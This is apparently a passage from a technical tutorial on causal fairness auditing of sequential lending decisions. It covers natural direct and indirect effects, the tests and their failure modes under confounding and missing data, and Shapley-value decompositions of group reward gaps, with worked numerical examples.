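IE = E[R(z1, S(z0), A(z0)) | z0] − E[R(z1) | z0]

SE = E[R(z1) | z0] − E[R | z1]

The first two are the direct and indirect effects again, except that "| z0" restricts the average to actual members of z0. The third, the spurious effect (SE), compares how members of z0 would do if they were in z1 with how actual members of z1 do. If the two groups differ only because of membership and its consequences, these outcomes are equal and SE is zero.

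*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) mentions birthplace as a possible confounder. Suppose 80% of z0 and 20% of z1 come from a poor region, and being from there lowers reward by 2 in both groups. Suppose z0 also loses one point directly and another through its lower level. Then DE is 1, IE is −1 and SE is −2 × (0.8 − 0.2) = −1.2. The observed gap is DE − IE − SE = 1 + 1 + 1.2 = 3.2, while the well-being gap is 2.

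Restricting the average to one group can change the result when the direct effect varies. Plečko and Bareinboim describe a startup that favours men among younger applicants and women among older ones, by 20 percentage points in each case. Half the applicants are young, so the ordinary NDE is zero. But the women tend to be younger, and among them the direct effect is between 3 and 4 percentage points in favour of men.

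### Where the common causes go

To apply the formula, an analyst has to decide which variables are common causes. Plečko and Bareinboim offer a template, the standard fairness model, that sorts everything on record into four sets:

- the sensitive attribute;
- confounders, which membership does not affect;
- mediators, which it may affect, such as the bank's scores and loans;
- the outcome.

Confounders may affect the mediators and the outcome, and may be associated with membership through some shared history. The analyst doesn't need to know how the variables within a set affect each other. In the data on reoffending predictions from Broward County, Florida, for example, race is the attribute, age and gender are the confounders, and previous offences and the severity of the charge are the mediators. In its basic form, the template rules out hidden confounders, apart from the shared history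 that links membership to the recorded confounders. Plečko and Bareinboim show that observational data can't identify any of the parts if an unrecorded cause affects both membership and the outcome.

It is not always obvious whether a variable is a confounder or a mediator. Plečko and Bareinboim list zip code as an example of a confounder, but in Zhang and Bareinboim's hiring example the applicant's location is a mediator, because believers choose to live near places of worship. If being in z0 is part of why a family lives in the poor region, the 1.2 points in the example above are part of the indirect effect, and the well-being gap is 3.2 after all.

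Selection can create the same pattern even if nothing causes a person's race. Suppose the two groups have the same ages in the population, but young members of z0 expect the bank to refuse them and don't apply. The z0 applicants will then be older than the z1 applicants, and if older borrowers do better, part of the observed gap will reflect who applied. Plečko and Bareinboim prove that the three parts are the same whether a common history or selection produced the association, and that only the interpretation of the spurious part changes.

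Deng and colleagues' sequential framework does not include the spurious part of the gap. They assume that nothing affects Z and that Z shares no background causes with the states, decisions or rewards. The observed gap then equals the well-being gap, which makes the well-being gap much easier to calculate from data. But if the assumption is false, the analyst will count the spurious part as an effect of membership. In the birthplace example, an analyst without birthplace on record would find that members of z0 receive 2.2 points less than members of z1 with the same level and credit, and would report a direct effect more than twice its true size. Recording birthplace as part of the state would bring the direct effect back down to 1, but the other 1.2 points would move to the indirect effect, and the supposed well-being gap would still be 3.2.

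The omitted spurious part can be large. Deng and colleagues adapted their logistic example from one by Zhang and Bareinboim and removed the confounder. In the original example, with the starting point at zero, the observed gap was 0.352, and eliminating the spurious part, about two thirds of the gap, would have reduced it to 0.121. A sequential analysis can include a spurious part, as *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (2025) does, although the effects it separates are those of the lender's policy on people's qualifications.

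## Testing whether the environment treats the groups alike

In a causal diagram, dynamics fairness means that no arrow runs directly from group membership to the reward or the next state. Membership may still affect a borrower's credit score and her chance of a loan.

Causal arrows can't be observed directly in a dataset, so Deng and colleagues look for their effects. They compute the natural direct effect (NDE) of group membership on both the reward and the next state. Both are necessary, as the earlier example shows. When the environment lowered z0 by one level a year, the NDE on the reward was zero every year, but the NDE on the next state was one level every year.

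If either NDE differs from zero, there is a direct arrow and the environment violates dynamics fairness. However, both NDEs can be zero even when there is a direct arrow.

### The identification formula

The NDE involves people with z1's membership and z0's states and decisions, whom nobody has ever observed. The identification formula replaces them with averages from the bank's records:

NDE(R) = Σₛ,ₐ (E[R | z1, s, a] − E[R | z0, s, a]) × P(s, a | z0)

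NDE(S′) = Σₛ,ₐ (E[S′ | z1, s, a] − E[S′ | z0, s, a]) × P(s, a | z0)

For each combination of state s and decision a, the analyst subtracts z0's average outcome from z1's. The NDE is the average of these differences, weighted by how common each combination is in z0.

Here is an invented bank with two score bands:

| Score and decision | Share of z0 | Share of z1 | z0's average reward | z1's average reward | Difference |
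|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, refused | 50% | 10% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Low, loan | 10% | 10% | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| High, refused | 10% | 20% | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| High, loan | 30% | 60% | 4.5 | 5 | 0.5 |

The NDE on the reward is 0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. The groups' average rewards are 3.8 and 2.25, a gap of 1.55, most of which comes from z0's lower scores and fewer loans. If z1's borrowers also finish the year 10 points above z0's borrowers who started with the same score, the NDE on the next state is 0.4 × 10 = 4 points.

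### What each step of the derivation assumes

The derivation begins with the definition of the NDE:

NDE(R) = E[R(z1, S(z0), A(z0))] − E[R(z0, S(z0), A(z0))]

1. Sort people by the state s and decision a they would have under z0, and average within each combination. This is only arithmetic. It gives a difference between E[R(z1, s, a)] and E[R(z0, s, a)] among the people who would have s and a under z0, weighted by P(S(z0) = s, A(z0) = a).
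2. Replace the averages among those people with averages over everybody. This assumes that no hidden cause affects both the reward and the state or decision. People who would have low scores as members of z0 must do as well as anyone else would with a given membership, score and loan.
3. Replace E[R(z, s, a)], the reward if someone set membership, state and decision to those values, with the recorded average E[R | z, s, a]. This also requires that no hidden cause affects both membership and the reward.
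4. Replace P(S(z0) = s, A(z0) = a) with the recorded share P(s, a | z0). This assumes that no hidden cause affects both membership and the state or decision.

Step 3 also needs records of z1 for every combination that occurs in z0, a condition called overlap.

Researchers who estimate natural effects usually also assume that no confounder of the mediator and the outcome is itself an effect of the exposure. *Perceived emotional support mediates the association between childhood family adversity and adolescent mental health*, a British study of teenagers, states this assumption. In a sequence of loans, last year's state could easily be such a confounder, because membership affects it and it affects this year's state. If it also affects this year's reward directly, step 2 fails. The Markov assumption rules out that direct effect, so the test relies on it for more than simpler algebra.

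### The procedure for a dataset

1. Make one row per person per year, with membership, state, decision, reward and next state.
2. Group the rows that share a state and a decision into cells. If the state takes many values, use narrow bands or fit a model of the reward for each group. In a wide band, say 600 to 700, z1's members may cluster near the top and z0's near the bottom, and the difference between them would look like a direct effect.
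3. In each cell that contains both groups, subtract z0's average reward from z1's.
4. Multiply each difference by the cell's share of z0's rows, and add up the results.
5. Do the same for the next state.
6. To get a margin of error, repeat the calculation on random resamples of people, keeping all of a person's rows together. Resampling single rows would treat ten years of one borrower as ten borrowers.

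The margin of error matters most when the bank has served one group much less than the other. Suppose rewards within a cell have a standard deviation of 3, and the cell holds 2,500 members of z1 but only 25 of z0. The difference between the averages then has a standard error of 0.6, so the test would usually miss a true difference of 0.5. Lee, Padh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* that lenders' predictions are less certain for groups with a history of exclusion, because there are fewer records of them. The same shortage makes a test of the environment more likely to miss a real difference for those groups.

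### The 2024 detection experiments

Deng and colleagues tried the formula in their Allocation and Lending simulations, where they controlled how fair the environment was. In Allocation, a site's incident rate falls by a fixed amount if the agency deals with more than half of the incidents, and rises otherwise. In Lending, a repaid loan moves some of the group to a higher credit score, and a default moves some to a lower one.

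Each group has one parameter that sets how favourable the reward is to it and another that does the same for the change of state. The test of the NDE on the reward kept the state parameters equal across groups and gave each group's reward parameter eight values between 0 and 0.5. This produced 8 × 8 = 64 environments, of which the eight with equal reward parameters treat the groups alike. A second grid of 64 tested the NDE on the next state, with parameters up to 1.0 in Allocation and 0.2 in Lending.

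In Allocation, the estimates were close to zero along the diagonal and grew with the difference between the parameters. The formula also identified the unfair environments in Lending. Deng and colleagues conclude that it can reliably detect violations.

The results show that the formula recovers a direct effect when its assumptions hold, but the simulations made this fairly easy. Both groups started in the same state (an incident rate of 6.0, or the same spread of credit scores), which simplified the comparison. The groups didn't interact, and one parameter per group governed each advantage, so z0 was unlikely to lose in some states and gain in others. The paper presents the estimates as heat maps and doesn't report how often the method raises false alarms or misses violations. An auditor with a few thousand real records therefore can't tell how far from zero an estimate must be to indicate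 a real effect.

### Opposite effects can cancel

Suppose z1 gets one point more than z0 in low states and one point less in high states, and z0 is split evenly between low and high states. The NDE is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0, so the test detects no difference even though the environment treats the groups differently in every state.

Plečko and Bareinboim, whose startup example has the same structure, call one measure of discrimination more powerful than another if the second must be zero whenever the first is. By this definition, the separate differences for each state and decision are more powerful than the NDE. If all of them are zero, so is their average, the NDE, but the average can also be zero when the differences are not.

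An analyst should therefore report every cell as well as the total, which also shows where a difference arises. In another of Plečko and Bareinboim's hiring examples, a company favours men by 10 percentage points, except among the most educated applicants. The NDE is 9.2 points overall but zero for the most educated, and the company argues in court that they are the only applicants it cares about. An auditor who publishes every cell makes that kind of selective argument easier to spot. But with many cells, some will show a difference by chance, so the analyst should correct for the number of comparisons or confirm a surprising cell in another year's data.

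In a sequential setting, a cancellation may not last. If the bank's lending raises the share of z0 in high states to 80%, the NDE in this example goes from 0 to 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, even though the environment hasn't changed.

A direct effect can exist even when the cell averages are equal. Suppose that, among borrowers with a score of 640, those in z1 finish the year at 630 or 650 and those in z0 at 580 or 700, with equal probability. Both groups average 640, but if the bank lends above 620, every z1 borrower qualifies next year and only half of the z0 borrowers do. This violates dynamics fairness, which rules out any direct effect of group membership on the next state, including on its spread. Comparing the share of each group that ends up above the bank's cutoff would reveal the difference.

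### The bank's policy changes the result

In the invented bank's table, z0 does worse than z1 only after getting a loan. The size of the NDE therefore depends on how much the bank lends to z0:

| Lending to z0 | NDE on the reward |
|---|---|
| No loans | 0 |
| The bank's current policy | 0.25 |
| Loans for everyone | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 |

The environment is the same in all three rows, but a bank that refuses everyone in z0 would get a perfect result, and a bank that started lending to them would appear to make the environment less fair.

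The NDE correctly measures how much z0 loses directly under the policy in force, but it is poorly suited to comparing two banks, or one bank before and after a reform. For those comparisons, the analyst should apply the same weights to both sets of cell differences. Even this won't help with the first row, because a bank that made no loans to z0 has no records of how z0's borrowers fare.

### When one group is missing from a cell

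Real lenders' records often contain only one group for a given combination of score and decision. Suppose a bank's cutoff is 620 for z1 and 660 for z0. At a score of 640, it lends to every z1 applicant and no z0 applicant, so there are no applicants from different groups with that score and the same decision to compare. A bank's records are less useful for testing the environment when its decisions separate the groups more sharply.

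A statistical model will still produce an estimate for an empty cell. Suppose the rewards at levels 1 to 4 are 1, 4, 6 and 7 for both groups, but all of z0 is at levels 1 and 2 and all of z1 is at levels 3 and 4. A straight line through z1's rewards predicts 4 at level 1 and 5 at level 2. Members of z0 actually get 1 and 4, so the estimated differences are 3 and 1. If z0 is evenly split between its two levels, the estimated NDE is 2, even though the environment treats the groups alike.

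A model's fit to the records does not reveal such errors. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives an example from the related task of estimating long-run returns, where the records cover three of the four possible combinations of state and decision. The true values lie between about 4 and 5.3. One set of estimates satisfies the equations exactly for the three recorded combinations, but is too high by 7 to 9 on those and by 10 on the missing one.

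It is safer to report what share of z0's records has a counterpart in z1 and to keep the rest separate. If the reward has known limits, the analyst can also calculate how much the missing part could change the result. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, and 80% of z0's records have a counterpart, with an average difference of 0.1. These records contribute 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 to the NDE. In the other 20%, z0 averages 0.5, so z1's unknown average could be up to 0.5 lower or higher, which contributes between −0.1 and 0.1. The NDE is then between −0.02 and 0.18, so its sign is uncertain.

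A bank can also fill the missing cells by lending to some borderline applicants at random. Lee and colleagues simulated this over ten quarters as a way to improve the lender's predictions. The lenders that did this finished with profits and fairness measures similar to those of the one that didn't, both when the data had no bias and as the researchers added more error to the repayment records. So collecting the data may cost the lender little, at least in a simulation. The researchers caution that random decisions can treat similar applicants differently, which customers may resent and the law may forbid.

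### Hidden confounders

In the previous section's birthplace example, a common cause of group membership and reward more than doubled the apparent direct effect. In lending, a hidden cause of both the decision and the reward is at least as likely, because loan officers learn things about applicants that are not in the database.

Suppose that at a given score, half the applicants in each group have steady jobs, which the bank doesn't record. A loan is worth 4 to someone with a steady job and 2 to someone without one, whatever their group. The officer lends to every z1 applicant, but only to the z0 applicants with steady jobs. The average reward is then 3 for z1's borrowers and 4 for z0's, so the environment appears to favour z0 by one point. If the environment actually lowers every z0 borrower's reward by one point, both averages are 3 and the test detects no difference.

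In this example, the bank's discrimination hides the environment's. Comparing people with the same recorded decision doesn't separate the two, because the bank selected borrowers more strictly from z0 than from z1. Recording what the officer knew would solve the problem, and so would lending at random, since the officer's impressions can't influence a random decision.

### Incomplete and noisy states

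Suppose the environment treats people with equal savings equally, but the state contains only the credit score, and z0 has lower savings than z1 at every score. The test will find that z0 does worse with the same score and decision. An inherited difference that the analyst didn't record will then look like unequal treatment by the environment.

The estimate is correct in the sense that "direct" means "not through the recorded state or the decision", and savings are outside the recorded state. But it would be a mistake to attribute this effect to the environment's rules. As with birthplace, adding savings to the state would move this part of the gap from the direct effect to the indirect effect. If the bank uses savings in its decisions without recording them, they also become a hidden confounder, like the steady job.

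A noisy score causes a similar problem. Suppose true scores average 700 in z1 and 600 in z0, and half of the variation in recorded scores within each group is random error. Someone from z1 with a recorded 650 has probably had bad luck, and the best estimate of her true score is 675. For someone from z0 with the same recorded score, the best estimate is 625. Among people with a recorded 650, true scores are therefore 50 points lower in z0 on average, so z0 will tend to do worse next year even in a fair environment. Lee and colleagues include measurement among the six kinds of uncertainty in their account of sequential decisions. They regard it as reducible with better data, and averaging several years of scores would reduce it somewhat.

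### Environments that change

The formula assumes the rules were the same throughout the records. Suppose a loan is worth 5 to anyone in a good year and 3 to anyone in a recession. The bank made 80% of its z1 loans in the good year and 80% of its z0 loans in the recession, because it only began lending to z0 recently. In the pooled records, z1's borrowers average 4.6 and z0's average 3.4, an apparent direct effect of 1.2, although loans were worth the same to both groups within each year.

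Running the test separately for each year removes this error. It also stops a bias in the early years from cancelling an opposite bias later, and shows whether a reform worked. However, it leaves fewer records per cell, and cells for z0 often have few already. Deng and colleagues leave both changing and partly observed environments to future work.

### Sensitivity analysis

Analysts can't test for a confounder they haven't measured, but they can calculate how strong it would have to be to change the conclusion. Suppose a hidden trait adds the same amount to everyone's reward and is more common in z1 than in z0 among people with the same score and decision. It inflates the NDE by its effect on the reward times the difference in how common it is. Subtracting this from the invented bank's 0.25 gives:

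| Effect of the trait on the reward | 10 points more common in z1 | 20 points | 40 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.05 | −0.15 |
| 2 | 0.05 | −0.15 | −0.55 |

A weak trait does not change the conclusion, but a trait worth 2 points that is 20 percentage points more common in z1 reverses it. The conclusion therefore depends on which part of the table is realistic.

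The study of British teenagers gauges the possible effect of an unmeasured confounder by leaving out each measured one in turn and recording how much the estimate changes. This assumes that an unmeasured confounder would matter about as much as a measured one. If omitting employment status raised the bank's estimate from 0.25 to 0.33, a hidden trait of similar importance could account for 0.08 of the 0.25, leaving 0.17. The assumption is optimistic if the bank failed to record the most important confounder.

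Another approach is to calculate the E-value, the smallest risk ratio that a hidden confounder would need with both the mediators and the outcome to fully explain away an effect. In a trial with Australian adolescents, *Potential Mediators of a School-Based Digital Intervention Targeting Six Lifestyle Risk Behaviours*, the largest E-value was just under 2, for a direct effect on tobacco use. The E-value for the effect on alcohol use was only 1.57. The researchers took these values as a sign that hidden confounding might explain their findings.

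More general methods give a range instead of a single corrected value. *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel, 2023) derives upper and lower bounds for the direct, indirect and spurious effects. A parameter Γ limits how strong the hidden confounding can be. Γ = 1 means there is none, and the bounds widen as Γ grows. The bounds allow for hidden causes that membership shares with the outcome, the mediators or the recorded confounders. They don't cover the officer who knows about steady jobs, because all three kinds of confounding involve membership. A bank would need a method that covers confounding of its decisions.

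*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends trusting an estimate when its range is narrow and collecting more data when it is wide. But a low enough limit on confounding makes any range narrow, so this advice is only as good as the limit the analyst chose. It is better to report the range under several limits. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) does so for a direct effect of sex. The lower bound of the estimated harm is at least 0.172 at every level of confounding it considers, so hidden confounding of that strength would not account for the whole effect.

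Repeated decisions make such ranges much wider. If hidden information can shift the odds of each loan by a factor of 1.5, the combined factor over ten yearly loans can reach 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. This multiplication affects any claim about how much the environment contributed to a ten-year return, but not tests of the environment one year at a time.

Fairness results often fail under much milder conditions. In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes, Andrews and Fishman (2024) examined the most common parity measures, which compare decisions or errors between groups, for three kinds of classifier on 14 standard datasets. They found that even minor biases in the data could undermine the fairness assessments. A natural direct effect (NDE) requires more causal assumptions than parity measures do, so there is little reason to expect it to be more robust.

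### How strong a claim the result supports

If an audit finds an NDE of zero, the bank cannot conclude from that alone that the environment is fair. In *Causal Humility*, Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) warn that failing to establish unfairness under one causal model is not grounds for declaring a system fair. They argue that the authority of a causal claim should match the evidence for it, and set out four requirements. Analysts should disclose the assumptions that matter, leave the claim open to challenge from other plausible models, accept "unresolved" as a legitimate result, and keep the institution's response in proportion to the evidence.

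Zanna and colleagues illustrate the problem with the Adult dataset, a standard collection of records on income, education, work and demographics. They ran three algorithms that infer a causal diagram from data on the same records and got three different diagrams. The first had a direct arrow from sex to salary and several indirect routes. The second kept the direct arrow but had no route from race to salary, so an analyst who ran only that algorithm might report that race has no causal effect on salary. The third had a complete route to salary only from marital status. Zanna and colleagues don't claim that the three diagrams are equally credible, and a bank that knows the order of its own procedures can rule out many diagrams. But the test for dynamics fairness assumes the diagram is correct, so any doubt about the diagram also applies to the result.

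They propose recording such doubts alongside the finding in a Causal Card, a short record of the claim, the causal model, the assumptions and omissions, how the finding held up under alternatives, its status and the action taken. The status can be stable, assumption-sensitive or unresolved, and applies to a single claim, not the whole model.

In the invented bank example, members of z0 received 0.25 less on average than members of z1 with the same recorded score and decision under the bank's current policy. The claim that the environment rewards the groups differently is assumption-sensitive, because a hidden trait that adds 1 point to the reward and is 25 percentage points more common in z1 would explain the gap. The claim about next year's scores would be assessed separately. If the bank had refused every low-scoring applicant in z1, the effect of loans on those applicants' later scores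 would be unresolved, whatever a model predicted.

The three labels have no numerical thresholds, and Zanna and colleagues haven't tested whether auditors would use the cards well. They recognise that an institution can play down uncertainty to get a system approved or exaggerate it to delay a remedy. An unresolved result is therefore not automatically a reason to wait, and they argue that uncertainty may justify extra precaution where the possible harm is serious.

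## Separating the decisions' share from the inherited share

The natural indirect effect combines the effect of a bank's unequal lending with that of the lower scores that members of z0 already had when they applied. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that a non-zero indirect effect doesn't show who is responsible. Responsibility is especially hard to assign for the indirect route in which membership affects the score, the score affects the loan, and the loan affects the reward. This route exists only if the groups' scores differ and the bank acts on scores.

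### A rule instead of a sum

Deng and colleagues avoid this problem with a rule that attributes the whole well-being gap to the decisions if the environment satisfies dynamics fairness and the groups' current states are equal. The rule works by elimination. It also covers later years, because in a fair environment next year's state depends only on this year's state and decision. Apart from chance, groups that start out equal can therefore diverge only if the bank treats them differently.

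The rule gives no answer when either condition fails. If the groups' scores differ, some of the well-being gap may be inherited, but the rule doesn't show how much. Deng and colleagues measure the inherited difference as E[S | z1] − E[S | z0], in units of state, such as 60 points of credit score. The well-being gap is in units of reward, such as $500 a year, so the inherited difference can't be subtracted from it directly. To convert between them, an analyst has to know what a point of credit score is worth, which depends on how the bank uses scores and what the environment returns on a loan.

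For the rule to work, the groups need the same distribution of scores, not just the same average. In the earlier example where both groups averaged 640, a bank with a cutoff of 620 would approve all of z1 and half of z0. The rule would attribute the entire gap to the decisions, even though the bank applied the same cutoff to everybody. Deng and colleagues' plots of the state gap in Lending compare only weighted averages, not distributions.

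### Replacing one mechanism at a time

An additive split needs all three parts in units of reward. One way to get it is to start with z0 and replace its mechanisms with z1's one at a time, recording how much the average reward rises at each step. *Why did the distribution change?* (Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues, 2021) sets out this method for explaining why any two samples differ. The example below uses invented numbers to apply the method to the three sources identified by Deng and colleagues, and is not part of their framework.

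There are two states, low (s = 0) and high (s = 1), and the bank either lends (a = 1) or doesn't (a = 0).

| | z1 | z0 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group in the high state | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Loan rate in the high state | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Loan rate in the low state | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Expected reward | s + 2.5a | s + 2a |

All three sources are present. Fewer members of z0 start in the high state, the bank lends less often to z0's low-state applicants, and a loan is worth half a point less to z0. (In a single formula, the expected reward is s + 2a + 0.5za, with z = 1 for z1 and 0 for z0.)

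In z1, the number of loans per person is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.64, so the average reward is 0.6 + 2.5 × 0.64 = 2.20. In z0, the number is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44, so the average reward is 0.4 + 2 × 0.44 = 1.28. The gap in average reward is 0.92.

Now replace z0's mechanisms in the order dynamics, decisions, states:

1. With z1's reward rule, z0's average becomes 0.4 + 2.5 × 0.44 = 1.50, a rise of 0.22.
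2. With z1's lending policy as well, z0 gets 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.56 loans per person. The average becomes 0.4 + 2.5 × 0.56 = 1.80, a further rise of 0.30.
3. With z1's states as well, everything matches z1 and the average is 2.20, a further rise of 0.40.

The first rise, 0.22, is the natural direct effect on the reward, and the other 0.70 is the indirect part. The indirect part splits into 0.30 for the decisions and 0.40 for inherited differences.

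The reverse order is just as legitimate:

1. With z1's states, z0 gets 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56 loans per person. The average becomes 0.6 + 2 × 0.56 = 1.72, a rise of 0.44.
2. With z1's lending policy as well, the average becomes 0.6 + 2 × 0.64 = 1.88, a rise of 0.16.
3. With z1's reward rule as well, it becomes 2.20, a rise of 0.32.

The gap is still 0.92, but the decisions' part has fallen from 0.30 to 0.16. There are six possible orders:

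| Order of replacement | Dynamics | Decisions | Inheritance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics, decisions, states | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Dynamics, states, decisions | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Decisions, dynamics, states | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Decisions, states, dynamics | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| States, dynamics, decisions | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| States, decisions, dynamics | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| Average | 0.273 | 0.223 | 0.423 |

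The values in the decisions column vary because the effect of switching policies depends on the states and the reward rule. The bank's two policies differ only in the low state, by 20 percentage points. With z0's states, 60% of people are in the low state, so switching to z1's policy adds 0.12 loans per person. With z1's states, 40% are, so the switch adds 0.08. Each extra loan is worth 2 under z0's reward rule and 2.5 under z1's, which gives the column's four values of 0.24, 0.30, 0.16 and 0.20.

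### Getting the missing averages from data

The bank's records contain only two of the averages in this calculation, 2.20 and 1.28. The full table needs six more, for combinations such as z1's states with z0's lending policy and reward rule. *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* (Quintas-Martinez, Bahadori and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to estimate the missing averages.

One method is regression, which applies z0's average reward in each state to z1's mix of states. In z0, the average reward is 1 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.6 in the high state and 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 in the low state, so the result is 0.6 × 2.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 1.72. The other method is reweighting, which counts each high-state person in z0's records 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times and each low-state person 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67, times. This also gives 1.72. With many variables, either the regression or the weights may be wrong, so Quintas-Martinez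 and colleagues combine them in an estimator that is still correct if at least one of the two is correct for each mechanism.

The split relies on the same kind of assumptions as the test for dynamics fairness, including no hidden confounder, but it needs more overlap. The natural direct effect requires records of z1 only for the combinations of state and decision that occur in z0, while the six orders also require z0's reward rule under z1's lending policy. If the bank never lends to low-state applicants from z0, there is no record of what such a loan would be worth to them, so computing the decisions' share requires a guess.

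### Averaging over the orders

The last row of the table is the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing what a team earns among its members. It averages each member's contribution over every possible order of joining. Budhathoki and colleagues adopted it because a single order risks being arbitrary. Economists use it for the same reason, and Shorrocks (2013) made it the basis of a general framework for breaking down inequality in *Decomposition procedures for distributional analysis*.

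The shares given by the Shapley value always add up to the gap. A mechanism that makes no difference in any combination gets a share of zero, so a bank that treats people in the same state alike has a decisions' share of exactly zero. Two mechanisms that always contribute equally get equal shares. Game theorists call this division fair because it has these formal properties, not as a moral judgement about banks.

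Quintas-Martinez and colleagues also consider replacing the mechanisms in a single order that follows the causal diagram, with causes before their effects. Here the order is states, decisions, then dynamics, and it requires only two of the six missing averages. They consider this reasonable when each mechanism's effect is about the same whatever the others are. With two groups, however, the results still depend on which group is the starting point, and neither is a natural choice, as last year would be in a comparison with this year. Starting from z0 and switching to z1's mechanisms gives 0.44 for inheritance, 0.16 for decisions and 0.32 for dynamics. Starting from z1 and switching to z0's in the same order lowers the average from 2.20 to 1.80, 1.50 and then 1.28, which gives 0.40, 0.30 and 0.22.

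Weitze (2025), in *Causal Attribution Bounds*, argues that no single split is uniquely right, even if we knew every counterfactual. In his account, each cause should get its individual effect plus a share of the effects it produces jointly with others, and any division of the joint effects is defensible, including the Shapley value. He recommends reporting the smallest and largest amount attributable to each cause. Over the six orders here, the decisions' part ranges from 0.16 to 0.30 (17% to 33% of the gap). If the joint effects could be divided in any proportion, the range would be slightly wider, from 0.14 to 0.30.

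Studies that use the same formula can still reach different answers. Budhathoki and colleagues applied Shapley averaging to the gap between men's and women's incomes in 30,718 US census records from 1994. They found that the gap arose mainly because men and women with the same education had different occupations, and that income differences within the same education and occupation contributed almost nothing. Quintas-Martinez and colleagues used the same causal diagram and averaging on a 2015 survey, where women earned $7.91 an hour less than men, and found that most of the gap was between men and women with the same education and occupation. The studies differ in period, estimator and outcome (the earlier one only recorded whether income exceeded $50,000), and any of these could account for the disagreement.

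### What the order means for responsibility

A bank that wants to look good would report 0.16, while a critic would report 0.30. Both figures are correct. The first measures how much the bank's unequal policy would matter if z0 already had z1's states, and the second measures how much it would matter if the environment were already fair. If the bank wants to know what it could achieve on its own today, the figure is 0.24, because nothing else would change. Weitze therefore advises people who face a specific decision to work out the best decision directly, and to use attribution mainly to communicate how a system works.

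Inheritance is the largest part of this gap in every order, and the decisions' part is never zero. Which of the other two parts is larger depends on the order, and the decisions' part exceeds the environment's only in the first row of the table. An auditor could safely report the first two findings but should leave the ranking of the decisions and the environment open.

The split also defines the bank's responsibility narrowly, because the decisions' part measures only the difference between how the bank treats z0 and z1 in the same state. Suppose the bank adopts z1's policy for everyone, lending to 80% of people in the high state and 40% in the low state. The decisions' part is then zero, and the remaining gap of 0.68 divides, on average, into 0.30 for dynamics and 0.38 for inheritance. Now suppose the bank lends to 80% of people in both states. The gap falls to 0.60, with 0.40 for dynamics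 and 0.20 for inheritance. The inherited part has almost halved, although nobody's starting state has changed, because the bank no longer compounds the disadvantage of a low state with a lower chance of a loan. Even a large inherited share may therefore depend partly on the bank's policy.

### More than one year

The example so far covers a single year, in which all differences in state existed before the bank acted. Suppose now that, in both groups, half of the low-state people who get a loan move to the high state by the next year, and everyone else stays where they are. The share in the high state rises to 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.68 in z1 and 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.46 in z0, and the reward gap in the second year is about 0.95.

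An analyst can treat the states at the start of the second year as inherited, as Deng and colleagues' step-by-step measure does, or count only the states at the start of the first year and let the bank's policy operate in both years. The Shapley averages for the second year's gap are:

| What counts as inherited | Dynamics | Decisions | Inheritance |
|---|---|---|---|
| States at the start of year 2 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.47 |
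| States at the start of year 1 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.36 |

About 0.10 of the gap moves from inheritance to the decisions. It is the lasting effect of the first year's refusals, which kept some of z0's low-state applicants from moving up. (This is the starting-date problem again, now with a figure attached.)

The analyst can treat the starting states, the policies for all years and the dynamics for all years as three blocks, each replaced as a whole. This leaves eight combinations to simulate, however many years the process covers. Replacing each year's policy and dynamics separately would show when the damage happened, but ten years would involve 21 mechanisms and about two million combinations.

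### Dividing the effect of a single action

*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for a related problem. The method estimates how changing one action in a recorded sequence of events would have changed the outcome, then divides that effect between the later decisions of everyone involved and the changes in the state.

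Their main example is a simulated patient with sepsis. At each step, an AI system recommends a treatment, which a clinician accepts or overrides. In the recorded case, the treatment failed. The researchers estimate that if the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10 and given vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) instead of mechanical ventilation, the treatment would have had an 82% chance of success.

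The method divides this effect in four steps:

1. Infer which values of the background noise are compatible with the recorded case.
2. Rerun the case with the new action, and note the outcome and all the later decisions. The chance of success rises by about 0.82.
3. Rerun it with the original action at step 10, but force the later decisions to be those from step 2. The chance of success rises by about 0.374, which is the effect that passes through the decisions.
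4. Subtract. The remaining 0.446 is what would be lost if the new action had not affected the patient's state directly.

The later decisions of the AI and the clinician therefore account for 45.6% of the effect, and the patient's state for 54.4%. This division has the same form as the one into natural direct and indirect effects, and Triantafyllou and colleagues present it as an extension of that result. It also depends on order in the same way, because the decisions change first and the state gets the remainder. In a second simulation, where software agents deliver objects on a grid, they show that the effect through the states, measured separately, and the effect through the decisions need not add up to the total. If the state changed first in the sepsis case, the percentages could be different.

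They do use the Shapley value to divide the part due to decisions between the AI and the clinician. In a larger experiment, they started from 600 failed treatments and selected 8,728 alternative actions that would each have raised the chance of success by at least 0.8. The separate effects through the AI and the clinician did not add up to their joint effect, with discrepancies of up to 95%, whereas the Shapley shares always did. The clinician's share fell as the simulated clinician trusted the AI more, and reached zero when the clinician accepted every recommendation.

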